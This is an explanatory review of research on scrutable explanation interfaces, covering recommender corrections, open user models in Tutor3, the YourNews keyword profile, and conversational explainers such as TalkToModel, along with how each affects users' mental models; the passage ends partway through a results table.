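# Scrutability in explanation interfaces: letting users question and correct an AI system, and its effect on mental models

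## What scrutability is and how it is supposed to teach users

An explanation interface shows a person why a computer system produced a particular output, such as why a shop recommended a book or why a mail program put a message in the junk folder. The interface is scrutable when the person can also tell the system that it is wrong and have it change. Most research on scrutable interfaces concerns recommender systems, which choose products, films, music or news for an individual user, and simple classifiers that sort text into categories. Designers hope that users' corrections will improve the output and that making them will teach users how the system works. The second effect is harder to test, and few researchers have tried.

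Suppose a shopper buys a wooden train set for a nephew, and for weeks afterwards the shop recommends toys, each with the note "because you bought a wooden train set". Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, treat the gift purchase as a typical case of a recommender working from a wrong assumption about its user. The shopper could object to the output (this marble run is of no interest), to the evidence behind it (the train set was a gift and should not count), or to the stored profile, if the shop has labelled the shopper a "parent of a young child". Amazon's recommendation page, as Jannach and colleagues describe it, had buttons for objecting to the output, by marking a product as already owned or uninteresting, and to the evidence, by telling the shop to stop using a particular past purchase.

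These corrections differ in how much they change. Rejecting the marble run leaves the train set as evidence, so the shop recommends a toy garage next. Discounting the train set removes its effects, except for anything the shop has already added to the profile. Researchers call a correction to one output, such as marking an email as junk, *instance-level feedback*. *Feature-level feedback* corrects the evidence that the system uses, for instance by telling a mail filter to give the word "invoice" less weight. A *user model* or *user profile* is what a system has stored or inferred about a person and uses to personalise its output. Judy Kay's work on scrutable user models, from around 2000, gave people access to their own user models.

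### The seven aims of explanation

Designers add explanations for many reasons unrelated to correction. Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish seven aims in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, and later reviews use the same list.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | In the toy shop |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "Shoppers who bought train sets also bought this" |
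| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | A button for "that was a gift" |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system | A record of how often past suggestions pleased buyers |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Small parts, suits children over five" |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "Nine in ten buyers gave it five stars" |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | One line with price and age range |
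| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Wording and layout that shoppers like |

The aims of an explanation can conflict. An explanation that persuades someone to buy a toy may lead to a worse decision, and one that shows how the system works may lower trust if the method looks crude. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example of a film recommended with the explanation "It is a funny comedy." This may help someone decide whether to watch the film, so it is effective, but it is not transparent if the system picked the film by comparing ratings across users, without considering genre. In their experiments on films and cameras, tailoring explanations to a person's interests made decisions worse, though it may have pleased people more. A report that explanations "worked" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which aim they met.

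In ordinary English "scrutable" means capable of being deciphered, which is closer to "transparency" in the list. Jannach and colleagues note that Tintarev and Masthoff extended the word to cover correction. Transparency means showing how the system works or why it gave an output, and it implies no power to change anything. Control, or steerability, is the power to change what the system outputs, whether or not the system gives reasons. Users had control without transparency in a study on the film site MovieLens. They could switch among four recommendation algorithms and see their recommendations change at once, but nobody told them what the algorithms did.

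Full scrutability requires a claim specific enough to dispute and a way of disputing it that has an effect. Shopr, a mobile shopping recommender that Jannach and colleagues describe, provided both. It explained a recommendation with "because you currently like blue", and users could click on "blue" to choose other colours, which the system used to refine its suggestions. An explanation of the general strategy ("we recommend what similar shoppers liked") gives users much less to dispute. Worse, some explanations come from a different process than the recommendations they accompany. A shop can search its sales data for a pattern such as "customers who bought X also bought Y" and attach it to a recommendation that another algorithm selected. A shopper who disputes that reason is disputing something that had no part in the decision.

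Scrutability has a precedent in software maintenance. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, and they explained their advice by paraphrasing the rules. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) suspect that these explanations were more useful to developers than to the doctors they were meant for. A developer who saw a bad rule could rewrite it. *Explanatory debugging* gives ordinary users a similar ability to correct a system, through a repeating cycle in which the system explains its predictions and the user explains corrections back to it.

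### Mental models and how to test them

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. A *functional* model is knowing how to use the system, such as knowing that discounting the train set makes the toy recommendations go away. A *structural* model includes how and why the system produces its outputs. For example, the shopper might know that the shop looks for products that the same people bought, and that it gives a gift the same weight as any other purchase. Functional knowledge is usually enough, but structural knowledge helps when the usual button doesn't remove the toys, because the shopper can work out what else might be producing them.

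An explanation is *sound* if each statement in it is true of the system, and *complete* to the degree that it describes the whole underlying system. "Because you bought a train set" may be sound but very incomplete if forty other signals also counted. A sound mental model is an accurate one. Mueller and colleagues, however, describe soundness as plausibility and internal consistency, and list truth separately as veridicality. A plausible explanation can be false, so anyone comparing studies has to check which sense of soundness each one uses.

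Researchers test a mental model by having people use it, most often by asking them to predict what the system will do with a new case. In a study that Mueller and colleagues recommend as an example to follow, Muramatsu and Pratt gave people web search queries, asked them to predict the results, and then asked why they expected those results. The reasons matter because a correct prediction may come from a wrong theory that happens to fit the case, or from a guess. With a sorter that has only two categories, guessing is right about half the time.

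Another kind of question gives a goal and asks which action would achieve it. For example, our shopper wants to stop seeing toys but still get gift ideas in December. Which control should they use? This kind of question comes closest to testing the skill that a scrutable interface requires, though a person with purely functional knowledge may answer it correctly. Researchers also interview people, have them draw diagrams of the system, or ask them why it might fail.

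Asking users whether they understand a system is much easier than testing them, but it doesn't measure their understanding. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, class users' own assessments as satisfaction and treat the mental model as a separate thing to measure. They point to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. More explanation may raise users' confidence and trust without improving their understanding. Nunes and Jannach, in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, similarly distinguish transparency from *perceived* transparency, because information can appear to explain how a system works without matching how it actually works.

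Jannach and colleagues summarise an experiment with 105 participants that compared ten ways of explaining film recommendations and measured transparency by questionnaire. A personalised cloud of keywords scored highest, while the same kind of cloud without personalisation fell into the lowest group. The personalised cloud may have revealed more about the system, or people may have liked a display about themselves. Questionnaire ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a prediction test could.

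Tintarev and Masthoff faced the parallel problem with decisions. They set aside people's own ratings of how helpful an explanation was, since these overlap with satisfaction, and used a measure from earlier work by Bilgic and Mooney. A person rates an item from the explanation alone, tries the item, and rates it again. The measure is the difference,

$$\text{Rating}_1 - \text{Rating}_2,$$

where a value near zero means that the explanation gave a fair impression and a large positive value means that it oversold the item. Tests of mental models follow the same principle: they compare what a person expects with what then happens.

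### How correction is supposed to teach

*Cumulative learning* is understanding of a system that grows over repeated rounds of explanation, correction and visible change. The hypothesis is a chain:

1. An explanation reveals an error in the system's reasoning.
2. The user corrects the error.
3. The system visibly changes.
4. The user revises their mental model in the light of the change.
5. The user's next correction is better aimed.

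It is reasonable to expect users to learn more from correcting a system than from reading its explanations. A correction can work as a small experiment. Mueller and colleagues describe contrast in explanations the same way, saying that if one thing varies and the result differs, that thing caused the difference. A shopper who tells the system to ignore the train set and sees the toy recommendations disappear has direct evidence that the train set was causing them. Correcting may also push people to work out for themselves why the output was wrong, and psychological research has found that people learn material better when they explain it to themselves.

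In their 2019 DARPA review, Mueller and colleagues discuss the idea mainly as "exploratory debugging". They think it has perhaps the greatest potential of any approach to explaining AI systems, and they report that it has given people better mental models, especially where users could reverse their changes. But all but one of the papers they cite for this claim come from overlapping teams around Todd Kulesza and Simone Stumpf, so the evidence is narrower than the claim suggests. Mueller and colleagues also describe a closely related method, adjustable replay, in which the user returns the system to an earlier state and reruns the same case with a feature altered.

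This process can fail at any step, starting with the explanation. An unsound explanation may hide the error or show one that does not exist. An answer to "why this?" may miss a fault that only an answer to "why not that?" would expose. People may also never find the explanation. Jannach and colleagues report a survey about Amazon in which more than 90% of participants knew that they could influence their recommendations somehow, but only 20% knew of the page with the explanations and controls, and about 8% had used it.

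About 75% of those participants found the option to exclude a purchase very clear or could guess its meaning. On average they thought the feature useful, but they had little intention of using it. When a different group was asked for reasons not to use it, about a third said they had no interest in recommendations in general. Roughly a quarter thought it was too much effort, another quarter feared bad consequences such as irreversible changes to their profile, and 19% were worried about privacy. These people were looking at a screenshot, so their answers are better evidence of a general reluctance than of what someone would do after repeated unwanted recommendations.

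If the user does make the correction, the system has to change in a way the user can see. Jannach and colleagues point out that recommenders typically do not act on ratings and similar feedback at once, and that the feedback may have no recognisable effect. A shopper who tells the shop to disregard the train set and sees more toys the next morning may reasonably conclude that the correction did nothing, even if the shop acts on it a week later. Mueller and colleagues also describe a moving target problem, in which a system that goes on learning from new data keeps altering what it can do, so an accurate mental model goes out of date. These changes also make it hard for the user to tell which effects came from the correction.

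People can also watch a system work without changing their mental model of it. The DARPA review describes a six-week study by Tullio and colleagues (2007) in an office, where displays outside four managers' doors estimated how interruptible each manager was. Nobody explained the displays to the eight workers who used them. Some believed that the manager set the display, or that it followed simple rules, and only three participants came to think of it as a statistical model. Mueller and colleagues cite the study in one passage to support the view that experience lets people discount their first misconceptions, but in another they report that the misconceptions persisted. The study tested repetition without explanation, which is only part of the proposed cycle.

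A related doubt is whether people can learn how a system works in general from explanations of single cases. Most experiments in the DARPA review gave participants reasons for particular outputs and left them to infer the rest. The review states that a clearer mental model "presumably" develops after enough of these explanations, so the cumulative-learning hypothesis rests mostly on an assumption.

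Finally, better understanding may not lead to better corrections, because the interface may have no control for the fault the user now understands. Counting corrections is a poor way to test whether understanding helps, since a user who understands the system well may fix it with two corrections while one who doesn't makes twenty.

If the users who corrected a system most also scored highest on a later test of their understanding of it, correction may have taught them, but there are other possible causes. They may have understood the system early, found that their corrections worked, and so made more of them. Interest in the subject could also have led them both to correct more and to learn more. To distinguish these possibilities, a study needs to test understanding before and after use, and randomly assign users to versions of the interface with and without correction, keeping the explanations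 the same. If it instead compared an interface that offers both explanations and correction with one that has neither, any gain might come from reading the explanations.

### How often researchers have tested it

Nunes and Jannach searched four databases in August 2016, retrieved 1,209 papers and kept 217 on explanations in systems that give advice. According to Jannach and colleagues, seven of those focused on scrutability. Transparency was by far the most common purpose. Among the conclusions of user studies, Nunes and Jannach found none that focused on scrutability or on debugging, which they list as a separate purpose.

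Tests of learning were nearly as rare. Only 40 of the 190 papers that proposed an explanation technique or described a tool evaluated it beyond a toy example. User studies mostly asked for impressions. The review counts 29 uses of questionnaires on subjective perception and four of a "learning score". Those four may not all have measured understanding of the system, because a learning score records how much participants learn by interacting with it, and they could be learning about medicine or cookery rather than the system's reasoning. The studies were also small, with a median of 54 participants across the 45 for which the review gives numbers.

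The search terms named decision making, decision support, expert systems and recommenders, so the search could have missed research on correcting mail sorters and other classifiers, and the count stops in 2016. In the DARPA review, Mueller and colleagues searched more broadly three years later and found much the same shortage. Few of the evaluations they examined looked at mental models directly, and those that did relied mainly on self-reports or interviews after the experiment. Some used a standard questionnaire about mental workload, which measures how hard people found a task but shows very little about what they understood. The reviewers contrast this with what they call a clear consensus in the field that users' mental models are crucial.

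## Editable user models in teaching pages and a news reader

Scrutable user models grew out of research on teaching software. A program that adapts its lessons to each student needs a record of what the student knows, prefers and is trying to do, and most early systems hid this record from students. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that students should be able to read it, trace each entry to its source and change it. Kay's group built web lessons with scrutable user models, and a group in Pittsburgh later added an editable profile to a news reader. Few students looked into how the lessons had adapted to them, and the people who edited their news profiles most tended to get the worst recommendations.

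### Kay's case for opening the model

Kay's *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001) imagines a reader called Jane whose electronic newspaper, Mynews, picks stories to suit her. The newspaper's user model includes a liking for Flipper films. If Jane wonders why, she should be able to open that part of the model and see that she gave high ratings to several children's films about animals and that an online service reported she had ordered some. Jane may also need the system's categories explained. Kay's *Learner Control* (2001) gives the example of someone who finds an entry for "minuend" in a model of their mathematical knowledge and can't say whether it is right until they learn that a minuend is the number from which another is subtracted.

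Kay later drew up a longer list of questions that a scrutable system should answer. The example in Kay's *Scrutable Adaptation* (2006) is a system that lists cheap hotels and restaurants for someone going to a conference. The traveller should be able to find out:

- what information the system collects, what it does with it and who else receives it
- what "prefers low cost travel" means, and how the system reached that conclusion
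- why this information appeared here and now, and what the system showed a week ago
- what it would show to a rich person
- how to change any of this

Kay ranked control first among the reasons for open user models. People who know that a system has tailored a page to them naturally wonder what others see and whether they are missing something. Kay also cited the 1995 European data protection directive, which called for an intelligible account of a person's data and its source. Users can spot errors in a model, and programmers who expect users to inspect it have a reason to take more care. In teaching, Kay hoped that an open model would help students reflect on their progress and plan what to study next. Nearly all of these reasons would hold even if correcting a system taught people nothing about how it works. The learning Kay had in mind was mostly about the subject or oneself.

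To make such answers possible, Kay changed what the model stores. A conventional profile might hold the single value "prefers low-cost travel: yes". Kay's method, *accretion/resolution*, stores the evidence for such a value and works out the value only when a program requests it. The evidence may be something the user stated, something a program observed, information a program gave the user, or a guess from a stereotype or a rule. When the hotel finder needs the traveller's budget, a procedure called a resolver interprets the relevant evidence and returns a value. Because the evidence is kept, the system can list it for a user who asks why, and can reconstruct last week's answer by ignoring everything that arrived later. Users can block a source of evidence, limit what a given program may read, or choose a different resolver.

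*Learner Control* also sets out objections. Extra choices add to students' load and may distract them from learning. Some students may prefer that the teacher stay in charge, and some will enter false information, by mistake or on purpose. A system can limit the damage from false entries by keeping what students claim separate from what it has observed them do. Kay expected people to inspect their models only occasionally, perhaps when looking back at the end of a piece of work, but still thought the option worth having. Kay concluded that "we have no choice but to trust the learner with control", since students can always stop paying attention.

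### Lessons that show what they left out

Marek Czarkowski and Kay built a series of teaching systems on these principles: Tutor, Tutor2, Tutor3 and finally SASY. Tutor3 delivered courses on the web, such as an introduction to the Unix operating system. Students began by answering eight questions about their goals, background and preferences, and these answers made up their whole profile. Lesson authors attached conditions on the answers to some fragments of their pages, and Tutor3 included each of these fragments only if the student's profile met its condition. For example, students who had come to learn the material read that they would have "learnt" it by the end of the course, while those who had come to revise read "revised" instead.

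Each adapted page had a link at its foot, labelled "How was this page adapted to you?", which opened a list of the profile questions that had affected the page, with the student's answers. Beside each answer, a "show me" link opened a copy of the page in a new window, with the fragments included because of that answer on a green background and those excluded because of it in red. Pointing at an icon in a coloured passage showed the rule behind it, for example that the passage appears if the student's objective is to revise. To change an answer, the student clicked a picture of a head near the top of the page.

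Tutor3's explanations were sound because they showed the rules that had assembled the page. The red text also showed students what they would have read if their answers had been different, which answered one of Kay's harder questions. Tutor3 was easier to explain than most later systems because its profile contained no inferences. The designers left them out deliberately because they thought it unwise to attempt anything more complex until people could scrutinise the simple case.

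### Who found the explanation

Even the simple case proved difficult. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports a field trial of the first Tutor, for which 113 students registered. Of these, 29% explored the adaptation, and 27% of that group, about nine people, checked what the system had included or left out. Some users did not realise that they could change their answers later. Tutor also marked only the places where it had omitted something, without showing the missing text. Tutor2 was supposed to fix these faults, but users testing it could not scrutinise the adaptation effectively. The designers then rebuilt the explanations from scratch for Tutor3.

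Five people tested Tutor3, thinking aloud as they filled in a worksheet. Each played Fred, a fictitious student who wanted to learn Unix and had no interest in its history, so that everyone had the same profile and saw the same pages. They had to determine whether a page had been adapted to Fred, identify what had been included and excluded, predict how a sentence would read if Fred were revising, and then change the profile to check.

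| Participant | Reached the explanation | Understood the colours | Changed the profile | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, adult | With help | Partly | No | 50 |
| 2, adult | With help | Yes | Yes | 31 |
| 3, computer science student | With help, late in the session | Yes, once there | Yes | 20 |
| 4, computer science student | Unaided | Yes | Yes | 22 |
| 5, school student | A browser fault displayed it | Yes | Yes | 28 |

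Only one person found the explanation without help or luck, though most could read it once they got there. All five understood that the profile determined what they saw. The page where they filled it in had a notice at the top that they could change their profile at any time. Even so, after completing the page, participant 4 believed that Fred could not influence the adaptation, participant 3 thought it might be possible but didn't know how, and participant 5 did not at first realise that the answers could change.

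The question about the revised sentence was a small prediction test. Two of the five participants did not get the answer, although it was on the explanation page. Participant 3 had not yet found the page. Participant 4 had found it and understood the colours, but didn't realise it could also show the effect of a different answer.

Before discovering the explanation, participant 3 experimented by changing an answer in the profile, going back to the lesson and looking for differences. The cumulative-learning hypothesis relies on this kind of learning by correction. It partly worked here, since participant 3 correctly identified the text that Tutor3 had included for Fred but could not identify what it had left out.

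Giving five people a worksheet is a good way to find obstacles, and this study found a large one. It can't show whether people learn from making corrections, because the worksheet told them to look for the adaptation, the profile belonged to someone else, and there was no comparison group or later test of what they remembered. Czarkowski and Kay (2006) concluded in *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity* that users expect a system to adapt to them but do not expect to be able to control how.

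In SASY, the tools moved from the foot of the page to its right-hand side. A panel listed the parts of the user model that had affected the current page, each with a "Why?" link to the evidence behind it. A highlighting tool marked included and omitted passages on the page, and a profile tool showed each value, its meaning and the alternatives. Moving the tools should make them harder to miss, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to use them. In the doctoral thesis *A scrutable adaptive hypertext* (2006), Czarkowski accepts that people may scrutinise rarely, because it distracts them from what they came to do. The tools therefore have to work for people who have had no training or last used them long ago.

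### A news profile made of keywords

Tutor's students had written their own profiles. Most recommenders infer the profile from behaviour, so a user's correction changes a statistical summary that may already be quite good. Annika Waern's *User involvement in automatic filtering* (2004) examined that situation in news filtering. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) summarises its results as showing that editing could improve a bad or incomplete profile but typically harmed a good one, and that users could not tell good profiles from bad. Rudström and Waern's earlier *Can readers understand their profiles?* (2001) had set out to test whether people prefer the profiles that filter better.

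Waern's participants saw the effect of an edit only when the next batch of news arrived, after a considerable delay. Ahn and colleagues suspected that this delay was the problem, and that people who saw the results at once might learn from their mistakes and make better edits. This idea is close to the cumulative-learning hypothesis, and the group built a news reader, YourNews, that met the hypothesis's conditions unusually well.

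YourNews collected stories from 62 news feeds and sorted them into eight topics. It represented each story as a list of words with weights, where a word counts for more if it is frequent in that story and rare in others. The profile for a topic consisted of the 100 highest-weighted words from stories that the user had opened, either the last 20 or all of them. To rank a new story, YourNews compared its weights with those in the profile:

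$$\text{similarity}(p, s) = \frac{\sum_w p_w s_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w p_w^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_w s_w^2}}$$

Here $p_w$ is the weight of word $w$ in the profile and $s_w$ is its weight in the story. The score ranges from 0, when the profile and the story share no words, to 1, when their weights are in the same proportions. YourNews also lowered the scores of older stories.

The profile appeared beside the news as a set of words, with the most heavily weighted in the largest type. Users could click a word to remove it, which left it crossed out so they could restore it, and they could also type in their own words. Each edit changed the ranking immediately. Pointing at a headline showed that story's most important words, so users could work out which stories an edit might affect.

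Ten graduate students in information science acted as analysts preparing reports on school shootings and on food contamination. Each used the full YourNews for one topic and a version without the profile or keyword displays for the other. In each of two sessions, they spent 15 minutes on each topic. The first session used the news available on 6 October 2006, and the second added nine more days of stories. Annotators separately judged which stories were relevant.

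### What editing did to the recommendations

In the second session, more than 90% of the top recommendations were relevant in the version without the displays. With the editable profile, an average of about 71% of the top 20 were relevant. Together, the ten participants added 26 words and removed 29.

| Topic | Words added | Words removed | Relevant share of top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food contamination | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
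| | 6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| | 4 | 5 | 0.61 |
| | 6 | 0 | 0.61 |
| | 1 | 4 | 0.52 |
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| | 3 | 4 | 0.84 |
| | 1 | 15 | 0.30 |

On school shootings, the number of edits accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy between users, but on food contamination it accounted for only 16%. Leaving out the person who removed 15 words also cuts the fitted loss per edit on school shootings from about four percentage points to two. Ahn and colleagues found that the lines fitted best when they counted each removal as four additions, and they took this as some evidence that removals did more harm. The factor of four is very rough because there were only five people per topic.

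Bad recommendations may also have caused edits. The person with 15 removals began the second session with fewer than 40% relevant recommendations and ended below 30%, which would give anyone a reason to keep editing. But the same person got 95% in the version without the displays, so a general inability to use the news reader probably does not explain the poor results. Seeing the profile does not seem to have been the problem either, since the two people who had the displays and edited nothing got the best results.

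By the second session, participants wanted new facts, but they complained that the top of the list was full of stories they had already read. YourNews did little to detect repetition, and the keywords were the only controls. Ahn and colleagues suggest that some people removed keywords to push old stories down.

The formula shows how that could go wrong. Suppose a profile gives "school" a weight of 3, "shooting" 2 and "police" 1. A report with new facts about a shooting gives the same words weights of 1, 2 and 1, and scores 0.87. A story about school budgets gives "school" 2 and "budget" 1, and scores 0.72. If the reader deletes "shooting" to get rid of repeats, the new report drops to 0.52 and the budget story rises to 0.85. The deletion lowers the score of every story about shootings, whether or not the reader has seen it.

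The accuracy measure was somewhat unfair to these readers, because it counted a repeated story as relevant. An edit that pushed old news down could have lowered the score while helping the reader. However, these readers also produced worse reports. With the editable profile, 75% of the items in the reports were relevant, compared with 87% without it. Reports on food contamination covered 60% of the main events instead of 75%, and those on school shootings covered 71% instead of 78%.

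People still rated the editable version slightly higher overall, though none of the differences between versions was statistically significant. They felt they had more control, but not enough, and had expected their edits to have a bigger effect. Their ratings of the usefulness of adding words fell from 4.1 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between the sessions, the only significant change. Immediate feedback did not produce the learning the designers had hoped for, at least within two short sessions. Nobody tested whether the participants' mental models had improved. In *NewsMe* (2007), Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky studied another news system with an editable profile and likewise concluded that people should edit with caution.

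### Which failures a better explanation could fix

The main obstacle in the Tutor evaluations was that people did not notice they could inspect or correct anything. Improving the explanation does little for these people, because they usually miss it too. Tutor3's explanation was accurate and most participants could read it, but three of the five needed help to reach it. Better placement may help, as may a short tutorial. The Tutor3 evaluation recommends a tutorial but notes that it works only if students do it. The Amazon survey described earlier found the same problem on a much larger site.

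An explanation can do much more for people who want to make a correction but don't know which one. Tutor3 linked a particular answer to a particular passage, so a student who disliked the passage knew what to change. YourNews showed readers the words in their profile and in each story but left them to compare the two. Marking the words that had raised a story up the list would have made the comparison for them. Participants seem to have wanted something like this, since they found the keywords for each story more useful than the view of their whole profile. But no explanation could have identified a word to remove to stop the repeats, because no word was responsible. It could only have shown that editing keywords wouldn't solve the problem, and the designers would still have had to add a control for stories already read.

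Corrections that make the output worse are harder to prevent. Ahn and colleagues think that their participants, like Waern's, could not tell good performance from bad. One reason may be that a revised list of headlines shows what has risen but not the relevant stories that have dropped out of view. Participant 3 in the Tutor3 study similarly noticed the text that Tutor3 had included but not the text it had left out. Tutor3 addressed this by displaying the excluded material in red, and before a user confirms a deletion, a news reader could list the stories that the deletion would push down. YourNews had no such preview, so its results don't rule out that a better explanation of consequences would have helped.

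Editing keywords can also help. In a 1996 experiment by Koenemann and Belkin, which Ahn and colleagues cite, people using a search system did 15% better when they could see and change the terms it added to their queries. Searchers have just said what they are looking for, which may make it easier to judge whether a term belongs.

Designers could also limit the damage by storing a correction as Kay proposed, as one piece of evidence among others, so that a hasty deletion would not cancel everything the system had learned from months of the user's reading. But each correction would then change less. The YourNews participants already thought that their edits did too little, and softening corrections to protect accuracy would give users even less to learn from.

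## Asking a classifier why, why not and what if

A YourNews reader who was about to delete the word "shooting" could not ask beforehand how the deletion would change the list. Other interfaces answer such questions but don't let people correct the system. These interfaces help to separate two possible sources of learning, questioning a classifier and correcting it. If people can learn how a classifier works just by questioning it, they need to correct it only when they want to fix it.

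### Six questions about one decision

The computer scientists Brian Lim and Anind Dey sorted the questions people ask about context-aware systems (software that acts on what it senses, such as a phone that silences itself in meetings). People may ask what inputs the system used, how its model works in general, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if the inputs were different, and how certain it is.

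Suppose a lender's classifier gives each applicant a score $z$ and turns it into a probability of approval:

$$z = 0.5\,i + 0.4\,y - m - 2, \qquad P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $i$ is income in tens of thousands of pounds, $y$ is years in the current job and $m$ is the number of missed payments. The lender approves anyone with a score above zero. An applicant who earns £30,000, has been in the job for two years and has missed one payment scores $1.5 + 0.8 - 1 - 2 = -0.7$, so the lender refuses the loan.

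| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What inputs did you use? | Income of £30,000, two years in the job, one missed payment |
| How does the model work? | The formula above |
| Why did you refuse? | Income and job added 2.3 points, but the missed payment took off 1 and every applicant starts at −2 |
| Why didn't you approve? | The score was 0.7 too low; without the missed payment it would have been 0.3 |
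| What if I earned £40,000? | The score would be −0.2, still a refusal |
| How certain are you? | 67% in favour of refusal |

Only the formula lets the applicant predict every other case, and nobody could understand the equivalent formula for a large neural network. The "why not" answer gives one way to get approved, though an income of £50,000 would also have worked. The "what if" answer covers a single hypothetical applicant. Anyone questioning a complicated classifier therefore has to build a general picture from answers about particular cases.

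Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested whether such answers help in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (2009). More than 200 people saw examples of a simple system at work. In one version, a wearable device used body temperature, heart rate and pace to decide whether its wearer was exercising. Some participants saw only the examples, and others also saw one type of automatically generated explanation. The researchers then tested how well everyone understood the system.

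People who read "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. Those who read "why not" explanations performed adequately but understood it less well than the "why" group. As in the lender example, this may be because a "why" answer lists everything that went into the score, while a "why not" answer mentions only the missed payment and leaves the applicant to guess what else counts. The experiment is good evidence that the type of explanation matters. But both groups received their explanations along with the examples, so the experiment tested reading answers more than deciding what to ask.

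### From a typed question to a command

Conversational interfaces let people type questions in their own words. An influential early one was TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built for classifiers that work on tables of data. One of their examples concerns a classifier that predicts diabetes. A user asks what it predicts for patients older than 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) were ten points higher. TalkToModel handles this in three steps:

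1. A language model translates the question into a small command language. The commands select the patients over 30, raise their BMI by ten and request predictions.
2. The software runs the commands on the data and the classifier.
3. It puts the results into a written reply. The classifier predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group as it is, and for 69.9% with the higher BMI.

Other commands rank the features by importance, find the changes that would reverse a prediction, or look for patterns in the classifier's mistakes. TalkToModel also keeps the last selection, so a follow-up question about "these people" refers to the same patients. When several methods could produce an explanation, TalkToModel runs them all and picks the explanation that most closely matches the classifier's behaviour.

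During translation, the software blocks any word that the command language does not allow at that point. The resulting command will always run, but it may be the wrong one, and the user then gets an accurate answer to a question they didn't ask. The best translator that Slack and colleagues tried produced exactly the right commands for 77% of test questions about diabetes, 66% about criminal reoffending and 64% about credit. When a question needed a combination of commands absent from the training examples, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%.

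Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel's conversational interface with a conventional dashboard, where users click to find explanations. Healthcare workers and machine learning graduate students answered five multiple-choice questions with each interface. About 82% of the healthcare workers found TalkToModel easier, and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Among the students, 85% found it easier but only 54% said they would be more likely to use it. These percentages measure preferences, and participants had the interface open while they answered the questions, so the study provides little evidence about what they would have remembered afterwards.

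Language models have since improved enough that the translation step no longer needs special training. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced TalkToModel's conversational parts with a general language model that can call functions, and kept the classifier and explanations the same. The model chooses among 11 functions, with separate ones for why, why not and what if. Thirty people without specialist knowledge used both versions. With the new version, they answered 92.1% of questions correctly, up from 59.0% with the old one, and needed about half as many turns for each correct answer. Evidently, much of the difficulty with the old version was getting it to understand the question. But participants could again look up each answer in the chat, so the scores measure how well they found information rather than how good their mental models were.

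A language model that writes the reply can also misreport the result. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, between 6% and 9% of replies were not fully supported by the function's output. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, avoided this by never showing the results to the language model. The model picks the function, and fixed templates display what the function returns. Neither design helps if the function returns an unsound explanation.

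### Whether conversation improves understanding

In two controlled experiments, presenting explanations through conversation improved people's tested understanding no more than presenting them in other ways. In one of the experiments, the most fluent chat made people rely too much on bad advice. For *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, a study of explainable AI (XAI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. The system was right 70% of the time.

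One group saw only the advice. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation. Depending on the group, they used a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, a similar chat that steered them towards the features behind their own first decision, or a free-text chat that ran on the language model GPT-4.

He and colleagues report in their abstract that conversation improved understanding, but their hypothesis tests do not support this. People who used the scripted chats did not feel that they understood the system significantly better than people who used the dashboard. Perceived understanding depended more on people's general inclination to trust automation. Both groups did rate the system as more understandable and predictable than the advice-only group did, so explanations raised perceived understanding in either format.

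The free-text group did significantly worse on the objective measure than everyone else who had explanations. Participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers compared these with the features that had most influenced the system's prediction. This is a questionable test of a mental model. Someone who realised that the system gave too much weight to credit history, and so based their own decision on income, would score badly despite understanding the system well.

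The results on reliance are easier to interpret:

| What participants could consult | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
| Steered chat | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
| Free-text chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

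People given explanations abandoned correct answers much more often than people who saw only the advice, and those with the free-text chat did so significantly more often than dashboard users. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group would have done better by accepting all the advice. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth and that fluent conversation strengthened it. They added the free-text group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so its results are somewhat weaker evidence than the rest.

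Unlike the loan study, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do once the explanations were gone. The researchers trained a model to forecast bicycle rentals on deliberately limited data, so that it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Forty-two people practised on 16 forecasts. They saw graphs of how each feature affected the prediction and were told the true number of rentals. Half could also question a language model about the graphs, and the other half had a fixed page of written questions and answers. The researchers then took both kinds of help away.

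| Measure | Chat | Written answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% |
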